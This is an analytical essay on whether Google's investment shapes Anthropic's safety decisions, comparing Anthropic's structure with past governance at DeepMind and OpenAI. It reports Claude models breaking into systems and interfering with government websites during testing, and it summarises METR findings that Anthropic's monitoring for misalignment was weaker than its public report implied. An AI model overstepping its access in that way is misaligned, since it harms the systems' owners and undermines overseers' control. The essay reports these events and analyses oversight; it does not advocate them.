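The suspension makes some tests less realistic and may slow them down, which conflicts with any wish by Google for speed. But the disruption is modest, since Anthropic kept training and selling models. Anthropic also had little choice after its models had interfered with government websites. The decision shows that the company will respond to a public failure, and there is no sign that Google encouraged or resisted it.

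### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic wrote the first report before Google's April commitment and the second after it, so comparing the reviews can help show whether Anthropic's safety decisions changed.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating AI research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate.

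Anthropic published the second report in August, covering the period to July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It also admitted a failure in its protection against biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, it did not run its blocking filters on conversations with contractors, about 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The failure began long before Google's 2026 investments and ended in the month of the first one.

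Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Unpublished examples also suggested that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public version of the report implied.

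The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's handling of such a critical review suggests that the company wanted more than praise.

METR had much more access for its November work on whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

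The public August report had given a lower figure, saying that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

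The difference mattered because Anthropic's own policy set the threshold at two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concludes from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though this is her own view.

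Anthropic's lower public figure came after Google's money and favoured speed, since it postponed the point at which stricter rules might apply. However, the private report's central estimate was uncertain, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also had its own reasons to avoid declaring the threshold crossed while it prepared to list its shares. METR had found the February report's evidence weak too, so Anthropic was already drawing reassuring conclusions from thin evidence before Google's money arrived.

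Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. It said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Google is one of those developers, so if this is true, Anthropic was partly keeping its research from Google. The redactions do not show whether Google learns any of it privately.

### Safety as a cost in the prospectus

The founders warn in the prospectus that safety might slow the company down, but Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He writes that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

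He also points out that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Pausing that work would therefore threaten the plan it sold shares on. In his reading, Anthropic will give outside evaluators access whether or not its rivals do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

The listing is the obvious explanation for the prospectus's tone, because Anthropic was selling shares to people who might be put off by talk of extinction and had to avoid promises it might not keep. Google had been an investor for more than three years and had little need for reassurance from a public document.

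Amodei argues that the company's record is better than critics allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces his October exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed decisions from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal:

- It supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular.
- It put strict biological filters on its models, which also block some legitimate research.
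- It delayed the general release of Mythos.
- It refused to sell to companies based in China.
- It gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Calvin's list included the loss of the commitment to pause, about $500 billion in compute deals, and heavy spending on automating AI research. He also objected to a draft federal bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of state law, and to a letter that blamed the break-ins during testing on a faulty setup. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill and the letter better, but defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary flexibility.

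Google's interests fit neither list well. SB 53 also applies to Google, and the slower release of Mythos meant fewer early sales for Google's cloud, which resells Anthropic's models. The compute deals on Calvin's list benefited Google, but he also listed Anthropic's chip design team, which could eventually reduce the company's need for Google's chips. The federal bill might have helped every large developer, including Google and Anthropic, and no published account describes any role for Google in it.

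Since then, Amodei has proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). The legal limits Amodei proposes would slow Google's research as well as Anthropic's, so Google would have reasons to oppose them even if it owned no Anthropic stock.

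## Should a safety-focused lab depend on large technology companies for money?

A safety-focused lab can justify taking money from large technology companies only while it can afford to refuse the next payment. Some safety research needs the most capable models, and few other investors can supply the computing power to build them. But DeepMind and OpenAI also had protections for their missions, and much of that protection failed when it conflicted with what their main backer wanted or could offer.

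### The case for taking the money

*Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023, argues that safety researchers need access to very capable models. Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods work only on capable ones. In one of Anthropic's methods, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model does badly. Claude's break-ins during security tests in 2026 support the argument, because a much weaker model could not have got into those systems and its developers would have had no break-ins to investigate.

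Building such models costs far more than charities give away. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made about $41 million in grants in 2025, although it ended the year with about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 come to about $8 million an hour, so the Foundation's 2025 grants would have covered about five hours of them.

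A careful company at the frontier may also change how its competitors behave, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own frameworks. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law Anthropic supported that requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

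Anthropic's leaders argue that refusing the money would not slow AI down. In their view, Google would have spent its $33 billion on something else, perhaps Gemini, and less careful companies would have set the pace of development. Morley and colleagues present the Trust as a way to take commercial funding without giving investors control of the board.

Safety researchers' need to study frontier models is a good argument for having access to them, but a weaker one for spending as much as possible. Most of the compute Anthropic buys probably serves customers or trains new models, and only part supports safety research. In 2022 the company held back an early version of Claude because it did not want to speed up the AI race. By 2026 its main business plan was to have AI improve AI. A lab that first needs large investors for its research can later need them mainly to pay for its growth.

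Organizations without a frontier model also helped shape the scaling policies. METR, the nonprofit that later reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, helped develop the idea and promoted it to other companies. But METR can study the newest models only when their developers give it access, and the developers can limit what it publishes. Outside researchers can contribute a great deal, but they depend on the labs much as the labs depend on their suppliers.

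Even a lab that sells nothing may need money from large technology companies. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Within a year it had taken money from Alphabet and Nvidia and was using Google's TPUs. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another OpenAI leader who left to found a lab, gave their company a body like Anthropic's Trust.

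### The case against

Critics worry more that managers will adjust their judgement to suit investors than that an investor will give orders. Medicine offers some evidence that funding can have this effect. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the research network Cochrane found that studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results 27% more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Researchers could produce that difference without falsifying anything, by choosing a weak treatment for comparison or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect, because drug companies often design the studies they pay for and Google does not run Anthropic's safety tests.

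Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI promises so much money that even simple precautions are hard to adopt. He was describing the whole industry, but the point applies to Anthropic too.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the companies financing Anthropic's data centres could not stop it from training its next model, because their compute contracts are "written around the brake never being pulled." This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic can pause training and keep paying, but its fixed bills make a pause harder to propose.

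Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist until August 2026, seems to think ownership is a bigger problem than investment. He left to help found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research. He said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Yet Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its compute. Dean evidently thinks a company can stay independent on those terms, though by his reasoning Anthropic lost some of its freedom when it listed its shares.

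Another objection is that investors who are also rivals profit when a lab moves faster. This applies only partly to Google, because a faster Anthropic sells more Claude at Gemini's expense. It applies better to chip companies such as Broadcom, which Zinner reports bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing. Broadcom has no model that could lose customers to Claude, so it gains from almost any growth in Anthropic's use of chips.

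Competition critics also argue that a few companies now back most of the labs that might otherwise check one another. Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2023 that nearly every AI start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power, customers or both. Former FTC chair Lina Khan has raised similar concerns about conflicts of interest. The investments have overlapped more since then. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic. Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside shareholder and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

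These overlaps make it less likely that one lab will expose another's backer. If OpenAI researchers found that Amazon was pressing Anthropic to skip a safety test, OpenAI would have a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic would have the same reason if it learned something similar about Microsoft and OpenAI.

Supporters and critics of taking money from large technology companies disagree mainly about whether a careful lab has more influence on its industry than its investors have on it. The experiences of DeepMind and OpenAI have both tested this.

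### DeepMind and the promise of an ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology (Efrati, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*). DeepMind's founders said Google had accepted a ban on military use.

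DeepMind's founders may have given up money for these promises. According to the Oxford Martin School, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company, said that as far as he knew Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms" and that the ethics board was part of its appeal. He cautioned that he had not taken part in the negotiations.

Google never said who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything. DeepMind's managers spent years asking for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy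 From Parent*. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Google held all the formal power over DeepMind because it owned the whole company. DeepMind also needed Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders had their best chance to bargain before the sale, when other buyers were interested, and they used it to get a promise that nobody outside Google could enforce.

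DeepMind lost more of its independence when Google faced stronger competition. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive. Nolan reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations from Hassabis, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive himself.

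*Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, describes how little staff objections counted in Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. The author sent a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they had not acted on it by the time Google signed the contract. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. According to the author, the contract contains no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This is the account of one person who resigned over the deal, but press reports in April 2026 described similarly broad terms.

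Google's money did pay for important research, including DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. DeepMind's history supports the claim that a rich owner can give researchers resources they could not get elsewhere, but it also shows that an owner can withdraw a promise of oversight once keeping it becomes inconvenient.

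### OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI looked much better protected. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a business to raise money, and the nonprofit's directors kept control of that business. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion by 2023 but had no vote and no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. According to Gioino, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

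The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. The employees had a financial reason to want him back, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had the computing power to employ them and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there. The directors also explained their decision poorly, which lost them support they might have kept.

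It is less clear that the directors were defending safety. Gioino writes that they reportedly acted partly out of concern about it, but a law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that they had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of the safety of OpenAI's products. Either way, the episode shows that people a company cannot replace can limit its board's legal power. Microsoft affected the result without voting or giving an order.

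### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's investors later attached governance conditions to their money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion with its partners, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Google is not known to have attached a similar condition to its investment in Anthropic.

OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring, completed in October, turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors, and a Foundation committee can block decisions on safety grounds. The attorneys general could insist on these terms because they had legal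 authority over the nonprofit and did not need OpenAI's money, chips or jobs.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried doubts that the new arrangement constrains OpenAI's management any more than the old one did. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it oversees. He thinks nobody would have designed OpenAI's structure from scratch. Its leaders had to change a nonprofit each time they needed more money, whereas Anthropic's founders could choose their structure at the start.

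The nonprofit's board also lost a potentially important way to keep OpenAI's most powerful technology from Microsoft, its main backer. Under the original terms, the board could decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and Microsoft's licence did not cover such a system. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel has to confirm any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products last until 2032 even if it has (Microsoft, 2025).

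After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft owned about 27% of the business, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, which had let it match any competitor's offer.

Microsoft gave up more of its rights over OpenAI in April 2026, when it announced that its licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, more than the $13 billion it had promised to invest by 2023. Microsoft can earn a great deal from OpenAI without controlling it, but OpenAI still relies on Microsoft as a supplier.

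### How Anthropic differs

Anthropic's position is stronger than DeepMind's was after its sale, and in most respects stronger than OpenAI's in 2023.

| | DeepMind after 2014 | OpenAI in November 2023 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main technology backers | Google, which owned all of it | Microsoft | Amazon and Google, with smaller stakes held by Microsoft, Nvidia and others |
| Backers' votes | Full control | None | None on directors |
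| Protection for the mission | An ethics board that Google promised | A nonprofit board | The Trust |
| Who could override that protection | Google | Nobody legally, but the staff could leave | The founders and employees together |
| Result | Google ended the talks on autonomy | The board reversed its decision | No open conflict so far |

Anthropic has more than one backer and enough money from the listing to do without Google's next payment, a choice DeepMind never had. Google also owns too little of Anthropic to settle a disagreement by giving an order, as it could at DeepMind.

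Google would find it harder to do what Microsoft did in 2023. The published accounts of its contracts do not mention a licence that would let it continue Anthropic's research if the staff moved to Google. Hiring them away would also damage Google's own investment. Google has the chips and the cash to hire many of Anthropic's people, but some researchers have lately moved from Google to Anthropic, including Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and left Google DeepMind in 2026.

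Founder control makes Google less likely to be involved if a crisis like OpenAI's happens at Anthropic. Altman and OpenAI's staff had no vote on the board's decision, so they needed somewhere else to go. Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the Trust by voting. If directors chosen by the Trust dismissed Amodei and the staff supported him, the founders and employees could change the Trust's powers without help from an outside company. This protects Anthropic from a backer that wants to exploit a crisis, but it also gives the founders and employees a legal way to defeat the board, as Altman and his staff defeated OpenAI's.

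The public listing helped protect Anthropic's independence by bringing in money from investors who sell it nothing and by forcing it to publish its contracts, but it also added shareholders who can sell as soon as they dislike a decision. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* raises particular concern about index funds, which must buy the stock once it qualifies for an index and have no say over what Anthropic trains. The essay cites an estimate that they would have to buy about $4.6 billion of stock if Anthropic joined the S&P 500. That is less than half a percent of the company at its listing price, so index funds would probably affect Anthropic's decisions much less than founders, employees and suppliers do.

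### What could reduce an investor's influence

Each of the main proposals would reduce a different kind of influence, and none would remove all of it.

| Proposal | Influence it would reduce most | Influence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| More backers | Dependence on any one company | Shared pressure to grow |
| Publishing investor agreements | Conditions hidden in contracts | Informal requests |
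| Limits on investors' rights | Votes, board seats and private information | Dependence on compute |
| Independent audits | Informal pressure on particular decisions | The cost of a delay |
| Public compute | Researchers' dependence on companies | Most of a large lab's own dependence |
| Regulation | Pressure to match careless competitors | A supplier's control over new capacity |

OpenAI's experience suggests that finding other backers helps a lab depend less on one company. According to Directions on Microsoft, OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips alongside Amazon's planned investment. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, and in April 2026 it gave up its exclusive rights. Amazon's backing may not fully explain Microsoft's decision, since Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

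In announcing its May 2026 funding round, Anthropic described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion to the company in late 2025. These backers limit one another's leverage over prices and delivery, but the pressure to grow remains because all of them sell compute or chips. To reduce that pressure, a lab needs investors that sell it nothing, such as pension funds, and enough cash to keep operating if it disappoints them.

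Publishing investor agreements would make a company and its investor hesitate to sign a clause they would be embarrassed for others to read. Secrecy can also hurt the company. Anthropic could have avoided the mistaken suspicion about Google in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* by publishing the Trust's rules earlier.

The listing solved much of this problem, because Anthropic had to file its main agreements with investors. Competitors could exploit the terms that Rijo found blacked out, such as chip prices. Anthropic has less reason to hide anything that concerns safety. It and Google could publish the two rights in their side letter that remain secret, or state that neither concerns model releases, safety tests or governance. Either step would have almost no downside. Labs that have not listed their shares have no similar duty, so their investors' conditions remain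 much harder to check.

**Limits on investors' rights.** Anthropic already applies the most familiar limits to Google, which has no vote or board seat. It could also exclude safety decisions from Google's right to advise managers, if that right still applies. The OpenAI crisis shows that such limits are not enough. Microsoft had no vote or board seat at OpenAI either, but its computing power and job offers still helped to reverse the board's decision.

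No published outside review of Anthropic's safety work has looked for pressure from investors. To do that, a reviewer would need records of Anthropic's meetings and messages with Google in the weeks before a major release, and of any changes managers made to the tests or the schedule.

The Trust would be the natural body to receive an audit's results because Google has no power over it. An audit could find a request that Google made privately, and managers who expected an audit would be more careful about what they agreed to. It would be much less likely to find a case where a manager guessed what Google wanted and never discussed it. Occasional audits at times the company can't predict would still be worthwhile because nobody outside Anthropic can see these conversations now.

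**Public compute.** Governments have begun to build computers for researchers, but none has spent enough to replace Google's capacity. The UK spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025. That is less than Anthropic's average minimum weekly payment to Google.

Government compute could do more for independent researchers whose work the labs and their investors do not control. A university group with its own chips could study openly available models and publish results that embarrass any of the large companies. Government compute would also make a lab like Anthropic dependent on the government. If the US government had owned the chips Anthropic used during their disputes in 2026, it would have had another way to pressure the company.

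**Regulation.** Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because its competitors would carry on. A rule that applies to every large developer addresses that problem. It also helps managers who face an impatient investor, because they cannot agree to break the law in return for money or chips. The two attorneys general showed at OpenAI that outside officials can protect a mission when investors want to change it. SB 53 does less: it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not specify when they must stop.

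A lab that was legally required to pause would still have to pay its compute bills. Future contracts could let a lab postpone part of its minimum payments when a regulator orders a delay, and use the capacity later. Google would probably charge a good deal for such a clause. It would lose little if only one lab had to stop, because it could rent the idle chips to someone else, but it would have few other customers for them if every lab had to stop training at once.
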